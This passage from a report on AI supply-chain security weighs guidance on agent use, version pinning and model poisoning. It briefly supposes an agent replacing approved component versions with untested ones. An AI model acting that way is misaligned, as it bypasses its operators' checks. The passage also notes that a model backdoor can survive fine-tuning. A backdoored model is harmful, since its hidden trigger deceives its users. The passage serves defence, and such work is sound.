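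The sources disagree most about how freely to use agents. The May 2026 guidance advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Hugging Face encourages users to log in, give an agent access to the Hub and let it suggest what to do next. Following its advice on tokens limits the damage from a leak, but doesn't help an agent decide whether to trust a stranger's model.

The agencies want third-party components to be up to date, and OWASP recommends a policy for replacing outdated ones. This is in some tension with an approved list of exact versions, which keeps new files out until someone has tested them. A team can do both if the agent reports new versions and the checking program tests them before anyone switches. An agent told only to keep everything current would replace approved versions with untested ones.

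An owner shouldn't treat a suspicious model as clean just because somebody has fine-tuned it. The supply-chain guidance lists fine-tuning, compression and the removal of some weights among the techniques that can reduce poisoning and hidden malware. These may work against malware stored in the weights, which even small changes can break, but they are much less reliable against backdoors. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning if the attacker has prepared for it, as in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues.
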